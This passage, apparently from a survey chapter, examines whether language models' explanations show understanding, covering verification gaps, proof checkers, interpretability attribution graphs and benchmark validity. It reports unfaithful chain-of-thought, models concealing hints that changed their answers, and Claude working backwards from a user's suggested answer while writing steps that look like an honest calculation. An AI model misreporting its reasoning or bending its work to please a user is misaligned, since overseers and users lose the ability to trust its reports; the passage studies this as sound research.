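Many weaker models barely met it. Judging from its scores on the full set of steps, Llama-3.3-70B approved about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Another open model approved a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that an equation holds at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere.

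Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested newer models on whole proofs. They averaged the share of correct proofs a model accepted and the share of flawed ones it rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for the small model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models missed an error, they had often repeated the flawed reasoning and agreed with it, or had filled in a missing argument without mentioning that the proof lacked it. A teacher who knows the subject well can make the second mistake too, by reading into an essay what the student should have written.

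The researchers made use of this habit by prompting the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With this prompt and 11 others, a medium-sized open model identified nearly all of 140 errors. The model could evidently find most of these errors but didn't when simply asked for a grade. The prompts also made it more likely to reject correct proofs, so the researchers had to build a separate voting scheme to get balanced verdicts.

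Checking an answer may also involve producing one. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers to more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems their own solutions were often wrong, which led them to reject correct answers. Of the correct answers they rejected in this group, 39% involved such a mistake. Giving the judge a correct solution removes this difficulty. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap models given such a solution graded proofs as accurately as the strongest models.

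Zhou and colleagues also found that wrong answers are harder to catch when a stronger model wrote them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Weak models contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong ones made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. A model checking such a solution faced the same difficulty as a person reading the tidy argument for "a sugar cube".

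Some models judge answers worse than they produce them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured the gap between judging and producing on grade-school mathematics with older models. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5, the relative gap was −6.1% with one way of asking for verdicts and +1.8% with another, so its direction depended on the question format.

### Whether training one ability improves the other

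If producing and checking drew on the same knowledge, training either should improve both. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using three small Qwen2.5 models. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. In both cases, a program used the correct answers to assign rewards. The table shows average accuracy at solving six sets of new problems, and accuracy at judging a different model's solutions.

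| Model size (parameters) | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to check | Checking, before training | Checking, after training to solve | Checking, after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to check answers solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them. Their solutions were also much shorter, about a quarter of the length for the largest model. Training on solving did not reliably improve checking. It left the smallest model's checking almost unchanged and made the middle-sized model's worse.

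Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in checking answers. The largest model doesn't fit this conclusion well, since practice at solving improved its checking by 4.4 points, nearly as much as practice at checking did. The study tested only three small models, so it is hard to know whether this result is an exception or the start of a trend.

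A model can also become good at checking answers it never learns to produce. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model accurately told correct routes from incorrect ones but couldn't produce a single correct route.

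The paper proves that a judge that scores an answer by how much training has changed its probability can recognise correct answers that the model almost never produces. Suppose a model originally produces a certain correct route once in a billion attempts, and training triples the probability of correct routes but not of incorrect ones. The judge can now recognise the correct route, but the model will still produce it only about three times in a billion attempts.

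Training can narrow the gap even without an answer key. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They then used the last answer as a reference for training. The average gap shrank by 26% to 40%, and accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points.

### Why the two claims are compatible

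*The Generative AI Paradox* hypothesizes that models generate better than they understand, which seems to conflict with all this. Davidson and colleagues describe its results as a gap in the opposite direction and suggest that the tasks account for the difference. The tasks are only part of the explanation, because the two claims also make different comparisons. The generation-verification gap is between a model's own abilities to produce and check answers, while the formal hypothesis compares a model's understanding with that of people who generate equally well.

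GPT 5.4 checks old basketball scores better than it recalls them, but it might still check them worse than a fan who also recalls half of them. Davidson and colleagues didn't test any fans, so their results neither support nor contradict the hypothesis.

Whether checking is easier than producing also depends on the task. Almost anyone can name a European capital, but fewer people can say whether Podgorica is one. However, more people can confirm that Podgorica is the capital of Montenegro than can name that capital unprompted. Producing an answer is easier when many answers are acceptable, as with summaries and dialogue, than when only one is, as with lottery numbers. Checking is harder when the wrong options differ from the right one in a single detail than when they are far-fetched.

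### What a gap means for explanations

If a model is better at checking explanations than producing them, a poor explanation is weaker evidence that it lacks understanding. The model may be like a mechanic who can't explain how they knew the fuel pump was failing but would recognise the right explanation. Recognising sound explanations is evidence of understanding only if the model also rejects unsound ones. Llama-3.3-70B approved nearly every correct step of the competition proofs, but also about 90% of the wrong ones.

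The likelihood ratio of a model's "yes" is the rate at which it accepts correct answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A "yes" from Llama about a proof step has a ratio of about 1.1, so it provides almost no evidence that the step is correct. A "yes" from GPT 5.4 about a 2013 basketball score has a ratio of 6.7 (0.80 divided by 0.12). When Qwen2.5-72B approves a solution by Qwen3-32B, the ratio can't be higher than 1.2, because Qwen2.5-72B accepts 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong solutions. A model's approval of an argument may be weaker evidence when the argument comes from a model that is better at writing coherent ones.

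A model can also do the opposite and produce an explanation it can't defend. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models to write logical proofs and, separately, to judge whether individual inferences were valid. Models often used an invalid step in a proof but rejected the same step when they saw it alone. They knew enough to avoid the mistake but didn't apply that knowledge while writing, much as GPT-4o knew that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme. Even models that scored high on a single task were often inconsistent in this way.

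A model may also reject a sound step that it wrote itself. The proof is still correct, but it is weaker evidence that the model can tell why it is correct.

### Proofs that a program can check

Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models write proofs in a simple formal language and used an ordinary program to check every step, so no person or model had to judge whether a proof was correct. In one version, a step states that a formula follows from up to five earlier ones. The program adds the negation of the new formula to the earlier ones and looks for a way to make them all true. If it's impossible, the step is valid. For example, "B" follows from "A or B" and "not A", because "A or B", "not A" and "not B" can't all be true together.

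The program does not measure how convincing a proof sounds, and a proof can pass without explaining anything. OpenAI's models tried to submit single-step proofs, asserting that the conclusion follows from all the premises. The program could confirm that this was true, but a reader would not learn why. Arkoudas and Batzoglou then set the limit of five to force the models to break the reasoning into parts.

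Some of the problems have a short proof that takes a good idea to find. In one family, tasks form a pyramid. Each task can be completed in two ways, and each one above the bottom row depends on the two below it. A proof has to show that the task at the top can be completed. With 11 tasks in the bottom row, there are 2,048 combinations of ways to complete that row alone, so a proof that went through them one by one would be very long. It is much shorter to prove, working up row by row, that each task can be completed however the two below it were completed, which takes 55 intermediate results.

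A model that finds the short proof has found a useful pattern, but the checker would also accept the long one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou generated their reference proofs for these problems with a program that follows the row-by-row recipe. Those proofs are correct, although the program can't explain anything.

Mathematicians use the same approach on a larger scale with Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean that reached the standard of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to trust the model's explanation of it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and Lean's check doesn't show whether the model could use the same idea in another problem.

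No program can fully check most explanations. A program can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but an explanation of why iron rusts also has to describe correctly what happens to the iron.

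## What happens inside a model when it explains and when it acts

GPT-4o defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then broke it, but its answers don't reveal how that happened. *Interpretability* research looks for such causes by examining the numbers inside a model while it works. Researchers have traced a few simple answers closely enough to compare the method a model used with the one it described.

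### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each of its layers reads from the list, computes something and adds the result back. Researchers look for *features*, which are patterns in these numbers that stand for particular things. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in any language. If researchers strengthen this feature, the model keeps bringing up the bridge. A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out a procedure, such as addition.

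*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how features lead to answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, that replaces part of the model with an approximate copy built from features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used this copy to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features activated which others between the prompt and the answer. They then removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand.

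Because the copy is imperfect, a graph is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap features in the real model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". That would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas.

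### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The graph contained two main pathways. One estimated the sum as "near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. This method works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart.

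Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). But the graph for this conversation contained the same estimating and last-digit features as before. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its way of adding developed because it led to correct predictions. Schoolbooks teach carrying, and few texts describe adding by combining a rough estimate with the last digit.

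The model also uses its last-digit pathway in text that doesn't ask for addition. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 helped it predict the year 1995, since the year before the journal's founding ended in a 9. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to work out when an observation would end. This is good evidence that the model can apply addition widely, which its explanation about carrying the 1 doesn't show.

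### A diagnosis that passes through the disease

In another test, Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a mild headache, nausea, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Claude which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name.

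The graph showed that the patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which then activated features for its other signs. This route is more useful than just associating the words in the prompt with other words that often appear nearby, which could also produce these answers. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis.

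Claude then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a warning sign. Unlike its explanation about carrying, this one mentions a step the model used, though it leaves out the rival diagnosis. Medical texts often reason from symptoms to a disease and then to further symptoms, so the explanation the model learned from them may just happen to match its internal steps.

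That patient was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues caution that it does not justify trusting models' medical answers. For another patient, a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain and gave a long, orderly rationale. The question is a good way to distinguish heart failure from a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, but this time the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. Both rationales read well, so a doctor could not have known from them that the evidence for the model's reasoning differed.

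### Testing whether self-explanations are faithful

The *faithfulness* of a model's self-explanation is the degree to which it describes the process that produced the answer. Most researchers test it using only the model's inputs and outputs. They add something to a prompt, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the addition. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then often chose (A) for a new question and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

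Researchers can also change a model's written reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the model could still reach the correct answer. This suggests that the answer didn't depend on the written reasoning, although the model might have detected a mistake and corrected it without writing the correction.

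Reasoning models write much more before they answer, which might make their explanations more complete. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave such models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models were much more faithful than other models, but that study used only hints that encourage agreement with the user. It also cites Cornish and Rogers's experiment with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so a single percentage can't describe how faithful R1 is. The difference may arise because a model has more reason to discuss a hint that conflicts with the rest of its reasoning.

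Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on standard benchmarks. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

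These tests all compare a model's outputs with one another, so Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank have objected that they measure consistency rather than how the model works inside. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this problem in one case by using attribution graphs. They asked Claude to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5. When the user claimed to have got 4 by hand, Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's figure, Claude's calculation changed to match. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 64, Claude correctly found 8, whatever answer the user suggested. Its written steps looked like an honest calculation in both cases.

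As models improve, their written reasoning may become a less complete record of how they solve problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Predicting a model's other answers

Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict what the model will do next. They call this *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer is correct.

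This example comes from a 2023 paper by Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which measures the *precision* of an explanation:

precision = follow-up questions on which the model answers as the explanation implies / all follow-up questions for which the explanation implies an answer

The paper also measures *generality*, which is how varied those follow-up questions are. An explanation that only implies what the model will say about eagles could have perfect precision and still be useless. The models' explanations had low precision, and the more plausible ones were no more precise. That fits the later user study, in which GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly improved their accuracy.

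An explanation can help people predict a model's answers (simulatability) without describing how the model produces them (faithfulness). Someone who believes that Claude carries the 1 will correctly predict its answers to other two-digit sums, because carrying and Claude's real method both give the right result. The false belief might lead to wrong predictions for longer numbers. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a rough estimate and a last digit don't determine the digits in the middle, so the model would need further pathways for those.

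### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't tell what caused their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Psychologists call such sincere but invented accounts *confabulation*.

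Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people who explain a choice often rely on common ideas about why people choose things, instead of observing their own thinking. Lindsey and colleagues give a similar account of Claude's claim that it added by carrying. So an inaccurate self-explanation can't by itself distinguish models from people. But the comparison is limited, because people tend to be better at reporting deliberate steps than at reporting why they chose a pair of stockings. A person who adds 36 and 60 and then subtracts 1 can usually say so.

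More basically, a model that misreports how it reached an answer may still understand the subject. Claude's account of carrying is false as a report of what it did, but it explains addition correctly, and a child could learn to add from it. Similarly, a chess master may see a good move at once and work out the argument for it only afterwards. If the argument is sound, it is evidence that the master understands the position, even though the master didn't use it to find the move.

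A faithful self-explanation can also be a sign that the model hadn't understood the question. For example, a model might truthfully report that it chose (A) because the earlier answers were all (A).

A model's explanation is weaker evidence of what it can do if it doesn't describe how the model gets its answers. If a person explains carrying and also adds by carrying, a listener can use the explanation to predict which sums the person will probably get right. If a model explains carrying but adds some other way, the listener can predict much less from the explanation, and the model's addition has to be tested separately. This is less of a problem if the model writes out the carrying steps before it answers, since those steps can then help determine the answer.

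### When understanding has many parts

Queloz and Beckmann base a general account of understanding on findings like these. They argue that a model can explain a concept without being able to apply it, or the reverse, because separate circuits may support each ability. They call models *polyphonic*, after music with several independent voices, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer.

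Some of these mechanisms are very general. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes eight months after June. It turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. In other cases, several mechanisms can do the same job. Researchers searched GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, for a circuit that could do a task by itself. They repeated the search twenty times and found multiple circuits with little overlap. An inactive circuit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is guessing.

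The use of a crude shortcut is also not a good reason to dismiss an answer. When adding 36 and 59, the estimate of 92 and the final digit of 5 together give 95, though neither is enough alone.

On this account, a model's failure can have at least five causes.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound circuitry is absent | A small network learning to add has so far only memorised its examples | More pre-training |
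| It is dormant | Some of Llama-3's methods for arithmetic become active only for certain ranges of numbers | Further training after pre-training |
| It is misapplied | A model has an accurate map but loses track of its own position | Further training after pre-training |
| Other mechanisms outvote it | A circuit judges an argument's logic correctly, but the strange content sways the answer | Further training after pre-training |
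| It is short of computation | A model has to answer at once | More written steps |

Vafa and colleagues' Manhattan model produced routes that implied nonexistent roads. Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas later examined the model's internal activity and recovered an accurate map of Manhattan. The errors arose because the model represented its position on this map too weakly, especially on detours or on trips twice as long as those in its training. Their study had not yet appeared when Queloz and Beckmann described it, so others have had little chance to check it. If the finding holds up, it shows that a tester can correctly identify a model's mistakes and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the model has learned.

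An experiment on matching brackets provides some of the evidence that unreliable mechanisms in a model can override reliable ones. The model had both kinds, and when researchers strengthened the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%. The model already had the mechanisms it needed, so more instruction about brackets would not have addressed the problem.

Success can mislead in the same way. After researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews, it reliably told positive ones from negative ones. But it had learned which actors tended to appear in well-reviewed films, and swapping an actor's name often reversed its classification.

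### A definition based on circuitry

Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when the case correctly activates *sound circuitry* and that circuitry controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the extent that it reflects the parts of the subject that matter for the task, and how they depend on one another, well enough to give reliably correct answers when it is in control. Several mechanisms may have to work together, and they can differ from case to case.

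They also separate the *depth* of understanding, which is how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its *hold*, which is how reliably the model uses that circuitry. The Manhattan model would have fairly deep understanding with a weak hold. Another model might make just as many mistakes because it consistently uses a poor map, so its understanding would be shallow with a firm hold. A tester who sees only the routes may be unable to tell the two models apart.

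Their polyphonic reading of the rhyme case is that GPT-4o had real knowledge of rhyme, but this knowledge didn't control what it wrote. A graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation shows an example of such control. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model steered its line towards "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated a rhyme word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they studied. If GPT-4o works similarly, it may have failed to plan, or planned the wrong word, but no such graph of its answer is available.

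The polyphonic reading attributes more understanding to GPT-4o than the definition does. If circuitry for sound had controlled the missing word, the model would almost certainly have written one that rhymed. So by the definition, it probably didn't understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft", even if it understood the rhyme scheme when it explained it. "Polyphonic understanding" describes the model's abilities taken together, and someone who wanted a finished poem could reasonably object that the model lacked the relevant one.

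Another objection is that human minds have many parts too. Queloz and Beckmann agree, and cite the illusion of explanatory depth as a sign of this. They reply that people have ways of bringing the parts together, such as working through a problem on paper, so it is usually safe to infer one of a person's abilities from another. They expect written reasoning to help models do some of this too. One experiment supports that expectation. A base model, which had only been pre-trained, could already plan, check and backtrack. When researchers added a simple program that selected which of these to do next, most of the gap between the base model and a trained reasoning model disappeared.

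Claims about hidden understanding are difficult to refute. If a model fails, its defenders can say that the right circuitry was inactive or overridden by other circuitry. If researchers look for the circuitry and don't find it, another circuit may exist elsewhere in the model. Queloz and Beckmann therefore ask for positive evidence that sound circuitry is present, active and in control across a stated range of cases. This is reasonable, but a doctor reading a model's diagnosis can't obtain that evidence herself. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that she could still use behavioural tests, such as trying unfamiliar cases or changing the wording in ways that shouldn't affect the diagnosis, and that developers could publish evidence about their models' circuitry.

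The definition also departs from the idea that understanding shows in several linked abilities. Queloz and Beckmann treat understanding as relative to a task, so a model can understand how to explain a rhyme scheme without understanding how to use one. Some readers will think this is no longer what "understanding" means. Whether they are right makes little difference to what we can infer from an explanation. A good explanation is evidence about the circuitry that produced it, and whether the same circuitry also guides the model's actions is a separate question.

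### How much researchers can see

Most of the evidence about circuits comes from small models such as GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, or from networks trained for a single task. Queloz and Beckmann point to research suggesting that larger models are, if anything, better at forming general procedures. Frontier models therefore probably contain such circuits too, but they may not use them in a particular case.

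Lindsey and colleagues estimate that, even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, and each covers a small fraction of what the model computed. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to some parts of a prompt. In the cosine example, the graph shows how Claude worked backwards from the user's answer but not why it used that answer.

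In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. According to Lindsey, the team had worked towards one for years and now prioritizes research that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the common view that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. That view is the main reason researchers build approximate copies of models out of features. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. If this is right, researchers could study the original networks directly. They would still have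 to work out how the neurons combine, because knowing what each neuron does doesn't by itself explain how the network produces its output.

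## How to design a test that uses explanations as evidence

Researchers can't yet tell from a model's mechanisms whether it understands game theory or drug interactions, so most of the evidence has to come from tests. A test can mislead by measuring something other than understanding, such as how many textbook definitions a model has read. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly either.

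### What construct validity is

A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures. The idea came from a committee of American psychologists, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained it in detail in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Construct validity matters when no outside standard is good enough to check the scores against. An employer who tests applicants by having them arrange blocks doesn't need it, because the employer can check whether people with high scores turn out to be good workers. A test of understanding does need it, because there is no good enough outside standard for understanding.

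Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would mind failing too. Anxiety becomes more likely if high scorers also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly after painful electric shocks, and ambition becomes less likely if the scores are unrelated to social class or career aims.

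A *nomological network*, in Cronbach and Meehl's term, is the system of laws that links a property to other properties and to behaviour. The working definition of understanding is a small network of this kind, and it predicts that a model that understands haiku can explain, recognise, write and repair them. If the ability to explain haiku doesn't accompany the other abilities, the prediction has failed, but the failure alone doesn't show why. A test may be faulty, or, as Queloz and Beckmann argue, models may have no single property behind all these abilities.

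Validity is a matter of degree, and a tester can sometimes estimate how much a bias could reduce it. Suppose graders' scores for a set of explanations correlate at 0.50 with the number of words. The square of the correlation is 0.25, so a bias toward longer explanations could account for up to 25% of the variation in scores. The bias may be smaller than that, because a complete explanation needs more words than an incomplete one.

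### How well current benchmarks meet the standard

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the review looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human scores | 32.4% |
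| Error margins or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

Experts dispute 47.8% of the definitions, and only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted one. The standard was also fairly low, since an argument that the questions resemble real work could count as evidence. The percentages are approximate because the reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

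Borrowing questions from human exams can cause problems that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score therefore doesn't show how it would do with larger numbers.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing produce similar rankings. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked the models similarly, so they may not measure different abilities. One social bias benchmark's rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. In a typical question from that benchmark, Maria and John both go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody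 can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly.

Desai and colleagues then looked at how benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal score their answers. Each benchmark used multiple-choice questions, free answers that had to match a key, or free answers that another model graded. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as well as sharing a subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

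Tests that compare explaining with applying usually have another model grade the explanations but check classifications against an answer key. A weak correlation between the two scores might therefore come from the difference in format. A tester can check this by measuring each ability in both formats. For example, the model could pick the better of two explanations as well as write one, and write examples as well as classify them.

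### Choosing the questions

The most basic rule is to score explaining and applying separately, on the same concepts. A single average would hide the comparison the test is meant to make. If a model explains haiku and applies the concept of the sunk cost fallacy, that doesn't show whether it can apply a concept it explains. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro used the same concepts for both, but they relied on the models for the answer key. The tester or outside experts should write it instead.

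A task that tests whether a model can apply a concept should also require as few other skills as possible. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching people take a test, because a mathematics test on which most errors come from misreading the questions is partly a reading test. A prompt that asks for a game with three Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers has the same weakness, since a model can fail it just by repeating a number. The tester can drop the rule against repeated numbers, or measure separately how often the model breaks it.

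The test should use cases written after the model's training data ended, because the model may have memorized the answers to older ones. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their poems from recent competitions for this reason. Bean and colleagues also suggest keeping some questions secret and having a program generate new ones. They note that models scored considerably lower on new problems written to resemble GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than on GSM8K itself.

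A recently written test case can still be much like older ones. A haiku about a frog written yesterday resembles thousands of earlier haiku, so new cases should also change something that matters, such as by moving a syllable from one line to another. It is harder to make explanations new, because every correct definition of a haiku resembles the old ones. Tests can avoid this problem by using invented subjects. For example, researchers have had models work out the laws of a world where force equals mass times velocity.

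### Wrong options that are hard to rule out

A multiple-choice question is useful only if the wrong options seem plausible to someone who doesn't understand. On many benchmarks, the options themselves give away the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose the right option without seeing the question.

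| Benchmark | Correct from the options alone | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |

The small model had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, so these figures show how much information the options contain, not how much an ordinary model uses. Without that training, it got 23% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four. The extra options make a correct guess less likely, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and they were easy to tell from the right answer.

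Models can still help write wrong options if a person chooses among them. For *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, people marked in advance the wrong answers they expected to be most tempting, most of which models had written. In 346 questions, the model being tested gave the marked answers a higher probability than the right one about two-thirds of the time. The marked answers were partly valid, though, so this was a smaller mistake than giving a plainly false answer a higher probability than the right one.

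If the options are too similar, the question may be unfair. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found 15 exam questions that all 60 models tested got wrong. Very similar options were one common feature, but most of the 15 also asked for the "best" or "most appropriate" answer, and experts may disagree about which that is. So the tester should have several experts answer each question independently, and drop any they disagree on.

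Another solution is to leave out the multiple-choice options. Chandak and colleagues had models answer freely and used a second model to check whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. On mathematics problems with known solutions, they measured how well each method's verdicts agreed with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Checking against the reference scored 0.97 even when a very small model did the checking. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option on problems they couldn't solve without the options.

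### Fresh sessions, guessing and written-out reasoning

After a model explains haiku, its explanation stays in the conversation, and the model can use it to answer later questions. Those questions fairly test whether the model can follow a written definition. The tester has to start a new session to find out whether the model can use the concept without first being asked to define it.

A new session also makes it harder for a model to agree with itself. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) had models write two examples and two non-examples of a concept from a definition. The models then labelled all four texts, given only the definition. For absurdism, three of the models labelled all four texts absurdist, including the two they had written as non-examples. Either the writing or the labelling was wrong, and a tester who had asked only for examples would have missed the error.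 Running the test with and without the explanation in view shows how much the model depends on seeing it.

Raw scores on questions with different numbers of options aren't comparable, because guessing earns more on some than on others. If *p* is the share of correct answers and *c* the share expected from guessing, the usual correction is

corrected score = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Corrected for guessing, a score of 60% becomes 20% on yes-or-no questions and 56% on questions with ten options. But the formula ignores shortcuts. If a model can get 41% from the options alone, as on MMLU-Pro, 0.41 is the better value for *c*, and a score of 60% becomes 32%. The tester should print the raw score beside the corrected one, because the correction doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions, which can confuse readers. Yes-or-no questions also need as many false cases as true ones, so that a model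 can't do well by agreeing with everything.

The tester should run the same model with written-out reasoning switched on and off, asking each question several times in different words in both conditions. This separates what the model can do when it has time to work through the steps from what it can do in a quick reply. If the model does much better with reasoning, that suggests its failures without it come from too little computation rather than a missing ability.

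### Testing people on the same items

Giving people the same test shows whether a model's failures are unusual. Suppose a model defines a mixed-strategy equilibrium correctly and then gets 30% of the questions about it wrong. If economics students who also define it correctly get 5% wrong, a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from the model. If they get 28% wrong, the questions are hard, and the definition is about equally good evidence for both. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how people who gave correct definitions scored, so we can't tell which case their results resemble.

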